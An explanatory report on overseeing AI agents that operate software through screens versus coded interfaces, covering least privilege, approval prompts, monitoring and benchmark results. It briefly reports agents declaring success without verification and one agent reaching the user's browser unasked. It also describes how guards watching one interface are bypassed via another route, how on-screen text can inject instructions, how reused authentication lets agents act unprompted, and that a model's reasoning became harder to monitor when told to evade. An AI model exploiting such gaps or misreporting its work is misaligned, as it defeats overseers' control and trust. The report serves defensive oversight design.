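# Overseeing AI agents that use software designed for people

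## How agents operate software, and what overseeing them requires

An AI agent is a computer program in which a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, chooses actions and other software carries them out. Some agents use the same screens that people do: they receive an image of the desktop or web page, move the mouse, click and type. These are usually called computer-use agents, or browser agents if they work only inside a web browser. Other agents act through coded interfaces, which are sets of named operations that one program can call in another. To pay an invoice, a computer-use agent might open the bank's website, fill in the payment form and press a button, while an agent with a coded interface would send the bank's system an instruction to pay, specifying the payee and the amount.

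An agent can make the same payment through a screen or through code, but the interface affects how much a supervisor can see and block before the payment is made. An interface can be graphical or coded, and it can separately be broad or narrow, depending on how much it lets the agent do. A coded interface may offer only three operations or let the agent run any program on the machine, and a screen may show a whole desktop or a single form with one working button. The suspicion that agents working through screens are harder to oversee confuses these two properties.

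### One cycle of a computer-use agent

A computer-use agent works in a loop, receiving an observation, choosing an action and then receiving a new observation. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used test of such agents on real desktop software. In this test, the observation can be a screenshot of the whole desktop, including the mouse pointer and every open window. It can also be the accessibility tree, a structured text description of the screen that software provides for blind users' screen readers. The agent responds with a mouse or keyboard action, such as clicking at given coordinates, dragging, scrolling, typing text or pressing a key combination. It can also wait, declare the task finished or declare it impossible.

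Xie and colleagues model this as a partially observable Markov decision process. Each action moves the computer from one state to another, and the agent observes only part of each state. For example, a file that another program has just changed or a setting inside a closed menu is part of the state but may not appear on the screen.

OpenAI's developer guide illustrates the loop with a small task. The model has to check whether a "Filters" panel is open on a page, open it if necessary, and type "penguin" into the search box. Its first reply may contain only a request for a screenshot, which the developer's application captures and sends. A later reply lists two actions in order: a left click at x = 405, y = 157, then typing "penguin". The application turns the list into real mouse and keyboard input, captures the changed screen, and returns the new screenshot, labelled with the identifier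 of the request it answers. The loop repeats until the model stops requesting actions.

The two numbers in that click identify the search box only when read alongside the screenshot, which is why checking clicks is a worry. Screen control does not always rely on coordinates, though. OpenAI also offers a browser toolkit in which the application lists a page's elements by role and label, such as a button labelled "Create badge" with the short name "save". The model then specifies "save" as the element to click.

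### Tool calls, the command line and the mixture of all three

To set up tool calls, the developer gives the model a list of operations, each with a name, a description and a schema that specifies the operation's arguments and their types. The model replies with the name of one operation and a value for each argument. The application runs the operation and returns the result to the model, which then continues. A payment tool, for example, might require a payee and an amount. If the model gave a word instead of a number for the amount, the tool could reject the call before any money moved. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a review of research on agents, calls such interfaces the most legible available. The service that receives the call can authenticate the caller, check the arguments against the schema, record the request and return structured data.

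Many tools now connect to models through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets AI applications find and call tools and data sources. MCP makes systems compatible, but Zhu and Cai stress that it does not establish that delegating to them is safe.

The command line sits between the screen and the tool call. It is a text window in which a user types instructions to the operating system, and one line can copy a file, delete a folder or start another program. It is coded, since every command is text that software can store word for word, but it is rarely narrow, because it can normally reach whatever the user's account can reach. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the general trade-off. Mouse and keyboard actions are the most general, since they work on almost any visible interface, but they depend on precise aim and timing. Shell commands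 (instructions typed at the command line) and calls to an application programming interface (API), the coded interface that software offers to other programs, combine many small steps into one. That often helps efficiency and logging, but it also means that a single mistake can have wider effects. The paper also notes that low-level actions can be unsafe, since one click can confirm a deletion.

Current products mix all three. For GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, OpenAI recommends a method called code execution. In its sample program, the model gets a single tool, exec_py, whose only argument is a string of Python code. The code can move the mouse, click and type through a library called PyAutoGUI, and it can put those clicks inside loops and conditions. Although this is formally a tool call with a named operation and a typed argument, the argument is a program that clicks.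 Sorting agents by whether they make tool calls would therefore group this one with the narrow payment tool above.

Research systems do the same. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) sends its clicks and keystrokes through an MCP server while another part of the system runs shell commands on the same virtual machine, a simulated computer inside a real one. The mixture can also arise unplanned. In *Claude Fable is relentlessly proactive* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison describes asking Claude Code, a command-line coding agent, to find the cause of a stray scrollbar. He came back a few minutes later to see it open a window in his ordinary Firefox browser and then another in Safari. He had not told it to use browser automation, and he had thought it unable to trigger mouse or keyboard input in a window. Its terminal showed commands that opened a test page and searched the list of windows on his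 screen. One anecdote is little evidence of how often this happens, but it shows that an agent without a mouse tool can still end up working in the user's browser.

### Why developers want it, and how good it has become

Much software has no API, or has one that covers only some of its functions, but nearly all of it has an on-screen interface. An agent that can use that interface can start work in an old expenses portal or a government form without waiting for anyone to build a connection. TechRadar described GPT-6 Astra's appeal to businesses in these terms. Steelman Labs' *Computer use is far from solved* (2026), a sceptical essay from a company in the field, gives the same motive: most intellectual work happens inside software that an agent must first be able to operate.

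AI agents have quickly become better at operating software. In 2024 Xie and colleagues tested leading models on OSWorld's 369 tasks, and the best completed 12.24%, against about 72% for people. According to Steelman Labs, every major AI laboratory shipped a computer-use prototype in 2024 or 2025. By June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, a later version of the test. *OSWORLD 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) replaced it with a much harder set of 108 workflows, the median one taking a skilled person about 1.6 hours. Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of them in full and earned 54.8% with partial credit. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reported 72.6% with partial credit on the subset of tasks that need no internet connection, at roughly 40 minutes a task. The newest scores come from Anthropic's page for *Claude Fable 5.2*, which launched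 on November 9, 2026. On OSWorld 2.1, again offline and with partial credit, Fable 5.2 reached 89.3%, Claude Opus 5.5 87.2%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 81.5% and GPT-6 Astra 79.5%.

Astra appears twice in that history with scores seven points apart, so some of the rise since September may come from the change of test or settings. Partial credit can also be much higher than the share of tasks an agent completes. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, OSWorld 2.0 tasks have about 27 checkpoints on average. The partial score is the average share of checkpoints that an agent satisfies, while full completion requires every one. On Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard, Claude Opus 5 earns 77.67% in partial credit and completes 44.33% of tasks. Steel.dev, which collects published results, lists another Snorkel run of the same model at 68.31% and 31.43%. Benchmarks can also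 score agents too low. Qian (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, audited 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures and found 15.3% of the verdicts wrong, because the checker had rejected an acceptable result or the task itself was broken.

For a supervisor, the gap between partial and full completion matters more than the ranking. An expense claim that passes nine checks out of ten is still wrong, and someone has to notice. XLANG Lab found that the agents of mid-2026 dropped constraints the user had stated, missed messages that arrived during the task, guessed where they should have asked, and spent under 7% of their effort on finding and repairing their own mistakes. They seldom failed at clicking or coding itself. In *OSWorld-Pro*, Dong (2026) scored agents on more than 2,800 intermediate goals and still found misplaced clicks among the failures, along with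 actions unrelated to the goal. A supervisor may see a misplaced click on the screen at once, but will usually not see a forgotten constraint as quickly, because each separate action looks reasonable.

### Four jobs of oversight

Overseeing an agent involves four jobs: limiting what it can do, approving actions before they run, watching it and stopping it if necessary, and working out afterwards what happened. Most of this work happens outside the model, in the harness, which is the software that passes observations to the model, carries out its actions and holds its passwords.

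Limits are set before the agent starts and hold whatever it decides. The governing rule is least privilege, which means the agent gets only the access its task needs. A common way to apply it is a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what the agent's actions can reach. OpenAI's guide gives a very strict example, in which the model must open a panel on a parcel-pickup page. The application accepts only screenshots and left clicks, and the clicks must fall inside the rectangle of the control that opens the panel. It checks the coordinates again at the moment of clicking, in case the page has moved. All network requests from the page fail. This agent's interface is therefore narrower than most coded ones, even though it works through a screen and mouse.

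For approval of a single action, the harness stops before the action and shows an approval prompt, which asks a person to allow or refuse it. OpenAI advises developers to do this for purchases, destructive changes and sending data, which includes typing sensitive information into a form. Asking about every action is hardly practical. XLANG Lab counted an average of 318 tool calls per task with Claude Opus 4.7. At ten seconds each, approving them would take 53 minutes, more than half the time a skilled person takes to do the median task by hand. Developers therefore pass some of these decisions to an automated reviewer, a second model that allows or blocks actions in place of the person. OpenAI's coding product Codex has one called Auto-review.

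Watching means following a run while it can still be interrupted. OpenAI's booking demonstration lets the user see the browser, take control, hand control back or stop the run, and OpenAI's sample programs stop automatically after a fixed number of steps. The company also runs classifiers that automatically check the reasoning and actions of Astra-class models and halt activity that looks unauthorized. In ChatGPT and Codex, a paused task may come back to the user for review, but for API customers it stops. OpenAI reports that in tests that told the models to evade monitoring, Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which makes checks on the actions themselves more important.

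Reconstructing what an agent did requires an audit log, a record of what happened, who did it and with whose permission. The model's own output is a poor substitute because it can be marked "completed" before anything has happened in the software. In OpenAI's system, a request for clicks gets that status when the model finishes writing it, before the application has clicked anything. How long evidence remains available depends partly on the contract with the model provider. Anthropic keeps data from its Fable models for 30 days by default for safety monitoring, and OpenAI offers eligible API customers zero data retention.

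Four parties can do parts of this work, and their powers differ.

| Party | Limit | Approve | Watch and stop | Reconstruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | Chooses which accounts, files and sites to open to the agent | Answers approval prompts | Follows the screen, takes over, cancels | Checks the result and the session history |
| Employer | Turns the agent on or off for staff; sets account and network rules | Decides which actions need sign-off | Monitors company devices and accounts | Keeps company logs |
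| Developer | Defines the available actions and builds the sandbox | Builds the prompts or supplies an automated reviewer | Runs classifiers that pause or end a task | Holds prompts, replies and screenshots while its retention terms allow |
| Operator of the website or application | Restricts what an account or key may do | Adds its own confirmation step | Suspends a session or an account | Holds the server's record of what reached it |

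"Developer" often covers two companies, one that trains the model and one that builds a product on it. Under OpenAI's guide, the product builder is responsible for the session, the permissions and the cleanup. Employers had the first say over Astra, which at launch was off in business workspaces until an administrator enabled it.

Zhu and Cai add a distinction missing from the table. The person or institution that delegates a task may not be the one at the controls, and the people who bear the consequences may be neither. For example, if an agent pays a supplier's invoice to the wrong account, the supplier never gave the agent permission to act and has no way to stop it. Zhu and Cai argue that such people need their own ways to be notified, complain and obtain a remedy.

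## The argument from theory: what a click hides and a coded call shows

Most of the case against agents that work through screens rests on reasoning about how clicks and coded calls differ, and one small job is enough to test that reasoning. Suppose an agent has to give a colleague, Dana, permission to read but not change a repository (a store of program code and its history) on the code-hosting service GitHub. The organization's account is acme, the repository is payroll, and Dana's account is dana-k.

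### The same grant by call and by dialog

Through a coded interface the job takes one request, in the format that GitHub's *REST API endpoints for collaborators* describes:

```
PUT /repos/acme/payroll/collaborators/dana-k
{"permission": "pull"}
```

The first line contains the operation (adding a collaborator), the owner, the repository and the recipient, and the second contains the access level. "Pull" means read access, and the other values are "triage", "push" (which allows writing), "maintain" and "admin". A reviewer who sees these lines before the harness sends them can compare each part with the instruction. A short program can make the same comparison and refuse any request whose level is not "pull".

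On the website, a user gets the same result through a sharing dialog. GitHub's *Managing teams and people with access to your repository* lists six steps, which take about nine actions for an agent that makes each click and keystroke separately. The coordinates below are invented, but the labels follow GitHub's instructions.

| Action | What the agent sends | What a reviewer has to find on the screen |
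|---|---|---|
| 1 | Types the repository's address, presses Enter | The main page of payroll |
| 2 | click(1180, 214) | The "Settings" tab |
| 3 | click(142, 396) | "Collaborators & teams" in the sidebar |
| 4 | click(1105, 520) | The "Add people" button |
| 5 | click(720, 338) | The search field |
| 6 | Types "dana-k" | A list of matching names |
| 7 | click(700, 402) | Dana's name in that list |
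| 8 | click(612, 455) | The "Read" role |
| 9 | click(724, 610) | The button "Add dana-k to payroll", which completes the grant or sends the invitation |

Dana's access does not change until the ninth action, but nothing distinguishes that click from the earlier ones. The commands in the table are typical. In *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026), a safety benchmark for desktop agents, every agent used commands such as click(x, y) and doubleClick(x, y), none of which specifies its effect.

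A supervisor who saw only the middle column would learn the repository from the address and Dana's account name from the typing, but not the access level. Screenshots show what is missing, though not all in one place. The label on the last button gives the person and the repository but not the role, so anyone approving that click also has to check which role the agent selected just before.

### Inferring the effect of a click

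The most basic complaint about screen control is that a reviewer has to infer what each action will do. According to Zhu and Cai, the meaning of a click can depend on which window or field is active, timing, window layout, passing notifications, and application state that the screen does not show. A click at (724, 610), for example, gives Dana access only while a particular button is at that spot.

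However, an agent can also select a control by its label, as with OpenAI's browser toolkit. *Tactile* (2026) applies the same idea to desktop software through accessibility data. These data can include the actions a control supports, such as a button's native "press" action, which the agent can invoke directly. The ninth action would then read "press 'Add dana-k to payroll'", which a person can understand and a rule can match. *Tactile* recommends using such data first where they exist, but not as the only interface, because they are too incomplete. They also depend on the designer's wording. A button labelled "Confirm" has a valid accessible name, but a reviewer can't tell from it who will get access to what.

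The application itself contains the missing information. Gong, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Secure and Efficient Access Control Framework for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* that each control triggers an event handler, a piece of code that runs when someone clicks and determines what the control actually does. Someone with the program's source code could therefore work out a click's effect in advance, but a supervisor who has only an image of the screen usually cannot.

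People, on the other hand, read screens every day. In *API Agents vs. GUI Agents*, Microsoft researchers Zhang, He and colleagues (2025) count this in favour of graphical agents. Users can follow each click and text entry as it happens, whereas an agent that calls APIs often works in the background and shows its user only the outcome. The researchers base this on how the two kinds of agent work and do not test whether people who watch understand what they see. The GitHub example partly supports their argument, because the screens show two things that the coded request does not. The dialog lists the matching names before the agent picks one, so a reviewer can notice two similar accounts, and the access page displays a "Mixed roles" warning when someone has conflicting permissions.

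The request can mislead even a careful reader. If the agent leaves out the "permission" line, GitHub grants "push", so the shorter request looks safer but gives Dana write access. If Dana is already a collaborator with a higher permission level, the request that appears to grant her read access will demote her. GitHub then replies with only a success code, "with no other indication that the permission level changed". A request to remove a collaborator is more misleading. It contains only an operation, an owner, a repository and a user, but carrying it out also unassigns that user from issues and deletes the user's fork, a personal copy of the repository.

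A coded call therefore shows what the agent asked for, but not everything that will happen. It reliably adds arguments that software can compare with a rule, though this protects nobody unless a person or program makes the comparison. Changing "pull" to "admin" alters one word and leaves the call valid. More generally, Zhu and Cai point out that arguments can satisfy the schema and still be wrong, and that a technically successful call can break an institution's policy.

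### Least privilege without a list of actions

Applying least privilege means deciding beforehand what a task needs. This is easy for a coded call, which needs one operation, one repository and one access level. Zhang and colleagues note that a service can secure each API endpoint (each operation it offers at its own address) separately, with its own authentication, access rules and rate limits. An agent using a mouse, however, can click anything visible. The GitHub page with the "Add people" button also shows a role menu and a "Remove" button for every current member, so an agent sent to add Dana could change someone else's role or remove them with one stray click. A rule limiting the agent to certain regions of the screen would have to be rewritten whenever the list of members grew.

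Gong and colleagues ran into the same difficulty when they tried to write access rules automatically. Programs with an API or a command line come with specifications that can be used to derive the rules, but graphical programs generally do not. They also found that a list of operations is not enough, because the same operation can be safe in one context and dangerous in another. Deleting a file is fine if the user named that file, but risky if the agent chose it while clearing space. Similarly, granting "pull" on payroll is right for Dana and wrong for a contractor who left last month, though the two requests differ only in the account name.

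*TClone* (2026), which describes a system for quickly copying a running desktop for agents to work in, reports that an ordinary machine exposed more than 400 system calls (the requests that programs make to the operating system) and over 100,000 files. People and agents doing tasks such as browsing and coding used about a quarter of the system calls and a tiny fraction of the files. This is good evidence of excess access, but weaker evidence that anyone could have drawn up the right list before the task began, since the measurements record what the tasks turned out to use. The same system calls can also have very different effects. The calls that carry "pull" across the network would carry "admin" just as well, so blocking the unused three quarters would not stop an agent from making Dana an administrator.

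A coded interface doesn't guarantee a short list either. The command line is the obvious example, and GitHub's API is a milder one. To add a reader, an agent using one of GitHub's fine-grained access tokens (credentials that a program presents in place of a password) needs "Administration" permission with write access. GitHub accepts that same permission for deleting the whole repository, whereas an older type of token requires a separate authorization for deletion.

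The developer can further limit what the model can do by keeping the token in the harness and offering a tool called, for example, grant_read, which accepts an account name and always sends "pull" for payroll. The model can then choose only the account. The same method works for software operated through a screen. Zhang and colleagues describe vendors who wrap a series of menu operations in a function such as GenerateReport(startDate, endDate). The software still depends on a graphical workflow, but the caller controls only the two dates.

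### Working inside the user's session

An agent that uses a person's own browser also gets access to the accounts that person is signed in to. Gong and colleagues consider this a clear violation of least privilege, since the agent holds permissions comparable to the user's. *TClone* lists what a desktop commonly contains: browser cookies that keep the user signed in, SSH keys (files that log a user in to other machines), API tokens, local repositories, personal files and access to internal services. To give Dana read access, the agent needs administrator rights over the payroll repository. In the user's browser, it gets access to every repository the user administers, and probably to the user's email as well. It could also use the website to create an access token and continue working through the API.

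However, the application's own defences still apply. GitHub's *Sudo mode* describes how GitHub asks signed-in users to authenticate again before certain high-impact actions, including creating access tokens, adding SSH keys, sending organization invitations and adding team members. A user who confirms with GitHub's phone app has to type numbers into the phone, which an agent confined to the desktop cannot do. GitHub also enforces access rules, so a member cannot delete a repository if the organization's owner has barred members from doing so.

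These defences work only if the person who authenticated is still the one acting. After a successful confirmation, GitHub allows further sensitive actions for two hours without asking again, and each one restarts the two-hour period. Suppose a user confirms at ten o'clock to add an SSH key and hands the browser to an agent at eleven. The agent can then take sensitive actions without a prompt, and can continue all day if it takes one at least every two hours. GitHub's list of examples of sensitive actions is explicitly incomplete and does not mention adding a collaborator to a repository, so a user may not see a prompt before the ninth click. Large customers can partly address these problems with a feature in public preview that requires users to authenticate again through their company's identity provider before a protected action.

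An agent can click through software without inheriting the user's whole session, though lending it that session is common and convenient. A developer can instead give the agent its own account with administrator rights over only the payroll repository. Its clicks would then be about as confined as calls made with a token for that repository. Either way, the agent could add Dana, and it could delete the repository unless the organization forbids it.

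### Several routes to one effect

Complete mediation is the rule that every access to a protected resource must pass a check. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents*, illustrate what goes wrong without it with the example of a repository. The deployer guards the sharing dialog, but a command reaches the same stored permissions through code that nobody registered with the guard. An agent barred from the dialog can therefore get the same result from the command line.

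On the real GitHub, Dana could get access to payroll through a team or the organization's default permissions, as well as through the dialog or the API call. If an agent added her to a team that can already read payroll, a check on "add collaborator" would never run. The safeguards also differ by route. GitHub includes adding team members among the actions that require fresh authentication, while its documentation for the collaborator call lists only a suitable token as a requirement. It is also hard to tell afterwards which route was used, because the endpoint that reports a user's permissions does not distinguish a grant made on the repository from one made at the organization level.

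Zhu and Wang built 1,732 synthetic scenarios across five interfaces (screen, command line, API, script and MCP tool). A guard that watched only the screen judged 576 of them correctly, or 33.3%. This result follows from how they composed the set. It equals the 480 ordinary requests that the guard should allow plus the 96 forbidden requests made through the screen, which are one-fifth of the 480 forbidden requests spread evenly over the five interfaces. The result illustrates the logic well but doesn't indicate how often real agents switch interfaces.

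Actions that are harmless separately can also be harmful together. In another of Zhu and Wang's cases, an agent reads a confidential document through one interface and sends a message to an outsider through another. Each action is permitted, but together they disclose confidential information, and a guard that monitors only one interface detects only one of the two actions.

None of this is specific to screens. An agent with only the grant_read tool and an agent that can operate only the sharing dialog each have one route, while an agent with a browser and a command line has all of them. The screen matters mainly as a fallback. Zhu and Cai recommend that agents use structured calls where these are adequate and the screen where they are not, with the same policy and records for both. They warn that the fallback otherwise becomes a way around the controls. Systems that check an action's effect,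 whatever the route, are meant to meet this requirement.

### What can change before the click lands

A computer-use agent chooses its action from a screenshot, and the screen may have changed by the time the click arrives. In the GitHub example, the risky action is the seventh. If the list of matches is still loading, a new name can push Dana's down a line after the screenshot, and the click at (700, 402) selects somebody else. Asking a person to approve the click increases this risk, because the page has more time to change while the reviewer decides.

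The agent also misses things that appear and vanish between two screenshots. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Interface Usability Heuristics for Reliable Computer-Use Agents*, reviewed ten classic rules of interface design with this problem in mind. People watch the screen continuously, so brief messages and hints that appear only when the pointer rests on a control work for them. An agent may never receive them. Liu and colleagues then built pairs of similar interfaces and redesigned one of each pair with stable layouts, visible states and explicit controls. The agents' success rate on the tasks concerned rose by as much as 46 percentage points. The models tested were fairly small, so stronger agents may gain less, but the experiment shows that particular screens cause part of the problem and that designers could reduce it by changing them.

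Calls have this problem too. Zhu and Wang point out that between approval and execution, the name "payroll" may come to refer to a different repository, the organization may change its policy, or somebody may edit the object. The risk is smaller in one respect, because a request addressed to dana-k either goes to whoever holds that account or fails, while a click goes to whatever is under the pointer. An agent that selects controls by name gets much of the same protection, and so does a harness that rechecks the position at the moment of clicking, as in OpenAI's parcel-pickup example.

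The slowness of the dialog also has an advantage. Someone watching the agent add Dana has eight actions to notice that it has opened the wrong repository or typed the wrong name, and can take the mouse before anything happens. Zhang and colleagues value graphical agents partly for this reason, and Liu and colleagues want interfaces to stay readable so that people can supervise agents and intervene. The single call can be stopped only before the harness sends it. An approval prompt can provide that chance, so the dialog's advantage is the extra warning it gives, which helps only if somebody is watching. Neither paper tests whether this warning helps people catch mistakes. Liu and colleagues did study people, but to find out whether the redesigned interfaces were still comfortable to use.

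### Instructions hidden in what the agent reads

Language models receive their user's instructions and the material they work on as one stream of input, and they do not always distinguish the two. In a prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by placing text or images in material the agent will read, hoping the agent will follow the attacker's instructions instead of the user's. For an agent that works from screenshots, that material includes everything on the screen. While giving Dana read access, the agent may see the repository's description, the title of an open issue, a chat notification from a stranger and a web page in another window. Any of these could contain an instruction to add a different account as an administrator.

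The coded version of the job exposes the agent to almost no text that an attacker could have written. If Dana already belongs to the organization, GitHub replies to the call with only a success code and no text. This makes the call hard to verify, but it also gives an attacker nowhere to write anything.

Most jobs require more reading than this one, though, which weakens the contrast. An agent that fetches an issue through the API to learn whom to add receives the same words it would have seen on the page. Zhu and Wang cite AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that call tools, to show that tool results can also carry hostile text. The screen adds incidental material, such as the notification and the other window, that the task doesn't need and a call for the issue would not return. A developer can remove much of it by giving the agent a clean browser window. Only tests can establish how much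 the interface affects an attacker's chances.

The damage from a successful injection depends on what the agent can do next. With the grant_read tool, a hijacked agent can give the wrong person read access to payroll, which may be serious but is limited. In the user's signed-in browser, the same injection could lead the agent to the user's email.

### Graphical or coded, broad or narrow

Crossing the two properties of an interface gives four combinations, and the repository job can be done in any of them.

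| | Narrow | Broad |
|---|---|---|
| Graphical | A browser window locked to payroll's sharing dialog, with "Read" as the only role on offer | The user's own desktop, signed in to GitHub, email and everything else |
| Coded | The grant_read tool, which accepts an account name and always sends "pull" for payroll | A command line on the user's machine, with the user's keys and tokens |

The difficulty of listing actions in advance, the inherited session and the multiple routes all come from the breadth of the interface. They largely disappear for the locked dialog, but they affect the command line as much as the desktop, so replacing a desktop agent with a shell agent would solve none of them.

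The graphical interface itself causes fewer problems. A click can't be interpreted without the screen it was made on, it can land on something that has moved, and the screenshot that guides it may include text unrelated to the task. These problems also exist in the locked dialog, but the harm from a perception error depends on how much the agent can access. In the dialog, the worst outcome is that the wrong person can read payroll. On the full desktop, the same misplaced click could remove a colleague or approve a payment.

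In practice, screen access and broad reach usually go together. Developers give agents a screen in order to reach software that has no suitable API, and an agent restricted to a single dialog loses most of that reach. Someone also has to build the restriction, which may take as much work as building the missing API. It is therefore hard to test the theory by comparing ordinary products. A desktop agent and an agent with three API operations differ in both breadth and form. If the desktop agent proves easier to hijack or harder to follow, either difference could be the cause.

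## Tests of the same models through screens and through coded interfaces

To separate the effect of the screen from the effect of broad access, researchers would have to give one model the same tasks and permitted operations and change only how it sees and acts. Ordinary computer-use benchmarks do not isolate the screen's effect. Epoch AI found that agents can complete much of OSWorld with little or no use of the graphical interface, so a good score may partly reflect skill with commands. Two studies from 2026 come closer to a controlled comparison, but both measure how often agents succeed, which is only indirectly related to how easily a person can supervise them.

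### The same operations as buttons and as calls

The closer match comes from research on "embodied" AI, systems that perceive and act in physical surroundings. In *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) built four programs, each with on-screen controls for the tasks of one research competition. They then offered the same operations through a text API and compared the two interfaces on a subset of each competition's tasks, keeping the model and task inputs the same. The models were from Google's Gemini Flash series.

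| Competition | What the agent had to do | API score | Screen score |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLNVerse | Move through a 3D scene to a place described in words | 83.9 | 85.2 |
| DialNav | Reach a place by asking a guide for directions | 67.4 | 63.4 |
| OpenSUN3D | Mark the part of a scanned room needed for an action, such as a drawer handle | 26.7 | 28.1 |
| MeViSv2-Text | Mark the objects in a video that match a description of their movement | 95.8 | 94.6 |

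No pair of scores differs by more than four points, and agents scored higher through the screen in two of the four pairs. Both versions offered the same operations, so they differed in the form of the interface but not in its breadth. For these tasks, form alone made little difference to the agents' scores. Aggarwal and Welleck expected this of capable models, and they cite ApprenticeBench, a 2026 benchmark from NeoCognition, in which the strongest agents did as well or better through the screen. Two years earlier, agents with purpose-built APIs had done far better than those using screens.

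However, the programs were unusually easy to operate. The researchers built them for the agent, with a few clearly marked controls and no email window or chat notification beside them. The result is therefore weak evidence about harder software, such as an old expenses portal.

The comparison also provides little information about supervision, because two agents with equal scores could leave very different evidence of what they did. The screen agent could send up to 16 mouse and keyboard inputs in one batch, and it received a screenshot only after the last one. Someone following the run through those screenshots would see one picture for as many as 16 inputs, while a log of API calls would list every operation by name.

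### Desktop tasks by mouse and by command

In *GUI vs. CLI*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison with ordinary desktop software. They prepared 440 tasks in 18 programs, including the audio editor Audacity, the LibreOffice suite and the Chrome browser. For each task, both kinds of agent got the same instruction and starting state. The same automatic checks were applied to the final state, and an agent passed only if every check succeeded.

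The screen agents received screenshots and could only click, drag, scroll and type. The command-line agents used "skills" from CLI-Anything, a project that packages a program's functions as commands. They were allowed to use the shell to find and run skills and to inspect files, but not to edit files directly. When followed, these limits made their interface narrower than an ordinary command line. The researchers set the limits in the agents' prompts, so compliance depended on the model.

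The best screen agent, GPT-5.4, passed 59.1% of the tasks, and the best command-line agent, the newer GPT-5.5, passed 48.2%. These scores come from different models, but three models used both the screen and the command line.

| Model | Passed by screen | Passed by command line | Average time by screen | Average time by command line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 24.3% | 456 s | 254 s |
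| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.9% | 24.3% | 346 s | 249 s |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.1% | 25.2% | 245 s | 209 s |

Each of the three models passed about twice as many tasks through the screen as through the coded interface, though the screen took longer. Zhou and colleagues found that this was mostly because the skills could reliably satisfy only 37.6% of the automatic checks. They then had GPT-5.5 repair the skills until they covered every check, and its pass rate rose from 48.2% to 69.3%, ten points above the best screen agent. Because the repairs drew on knowledge of the checks, Zhou and colleagues treat 69.3% as an upper bound. Still, which interface did better depended on how much of each program someone had already turned into commands.

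The gaps in the skills lowered the scores, but a short list of operations also makes it easy to apply least privilege to a coded interface. Nobody chose these gaps for safety, and a developer who fills them to make the agent more useful will also give it more ways to cause harm. Even after the gaps were filled, GPT-5.5 scored only 35.3% on web tasks, compared with 88.2% for GPT-5.4 with a mouse, and its score on spreadsheets fell slightly.

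Zhou and colleagues also read 80 failed command-line runs and 80 failed screen runs. On the command line, 93.8% of the failures came from skills that lacked a needed operation or did not work as documented. With the screen, 61.3% came from mishandling a sequence of steps, such as missing a confirmation or stopping early, and 38.7% from failing to find the right control. One task was to draw a four-page diagram of a software system. The command-line agents created the pages, shapes and connecting lines directly, while the screen agents ran out of steps with the diagram half drawn. Another task was to add four chapter labels to an audio recording. The screen agents added them through Audacity's menus, but the command-line agents had no reliable way to put them into the project.

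Zhou and colleagues tested whether screen agents do better when told exactly which menus to use. With these instructions, GPT-5.4 worked about a fifth faster on 176 tasks, but its pass rate rose only from 59.7% to 60.2%. Written steps might still help a supervisor check the agent's run against them, although the study did not test that.

### Why a pass does not settle the question of oversight

Checks like these inspect the end state of the task. A run passes even if the agent opened an unrelated private file or changed a setting that no check covers. Supervisors at work have no ready-made program for checking whether an arbitrary job was done correctly.

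The two interfaces also make different mistakes hard to notice. Zhou and colleagues describe screen agents that took plausible steps, saw a window that looked right and declared success without confirming that the program had saved the file. A person watching would have seen the same window. The command-line agents tended to produce objects that had the correct structure but the wrong internal name or default value. The program would have supplied the correct one to someone using its menus. The command that caused such an error looks well formed in the log, so a reviewer would have to know the program's conventions to notice the error.

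When an agent works through a screen, the reviewer has to compare successive images to work out what each action changed. This is a separate skill from choosing the next click. Pillai, Nayak and Chen (2026) point out in *Desktop-Delta Bench* that current benchmarks mostly measure final success or the ability to locate something in a single image, and that neither isolates whether a model can reconstruct what happened between two screens. An automated reviewer that relies on screenshots needs that ability, and a high OSWorld score is weak evidence that a model has it.

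### Safety when nobody is attacking

Agents can do harm during ordinary work, without a malicious user or a hidden instruction. Two studies measure this for screen agents, but neither tested agents on the same tasks through a coded interface. They can show how often screen agents do harm under certain conditions, but not how much of that harm the screen causes.

In *RealGUINoise*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how agents handle the kinds of disturbances that occur in real interfaces. They added 42 kinds of disturbance to 172 web tasks and 35 phone tasks, including pop-ups that cover a button, pages that load late, incoming calls, and labels that contradict each other. Seven agents attempted each compatible task three times with a disturbance and three times without. For every task, the researchers had listed which actions and consequences would be unsafe. The safety score is the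 share of runs that avoided them, as judged by GPT-5.5. Its safety verdicts matched those of human annotators in 97% of the cases compared.

Every agent's safety score fell when disturbances were introduced. The scores of the five web and desktop agents fell by 3.2% to 20.3% in relative terms. Anthropic's Claude Computer Use, running on Claude Opus 4.8, had the largest of these drops, from 98.6% to 78.6%, which means its unsafe runs rose from about one in 70 to more than one in five. The two phone agents fell from perfect scores to 80.0% and 54.3%, but they were tested on far fewer tasks.

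Part of this decline arose because some of the disturbances were deceptive, such as a fake search bar and a misleading video thumbnail, and so added ways to do something unsafe. Even without deception, delays and interruptions reduced task completion by 35.3%, more than any other category of disturbance, while changes to the page's appearance reduced it by 16.0%. This fits the theoretical worry that a screen may change between the screenshot and the click.

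Selecting controls by label, a remedy that theory suggests, makes an agent's actions easier for a reviewer to read but may not make the agent more robust. When Wu and colleagues altered a page's appearance, several agents that selected elements lost more of their task success than those that clicked on coordinates. The agents differed in many other respects, so the researchers treat this comparison as exploratory.

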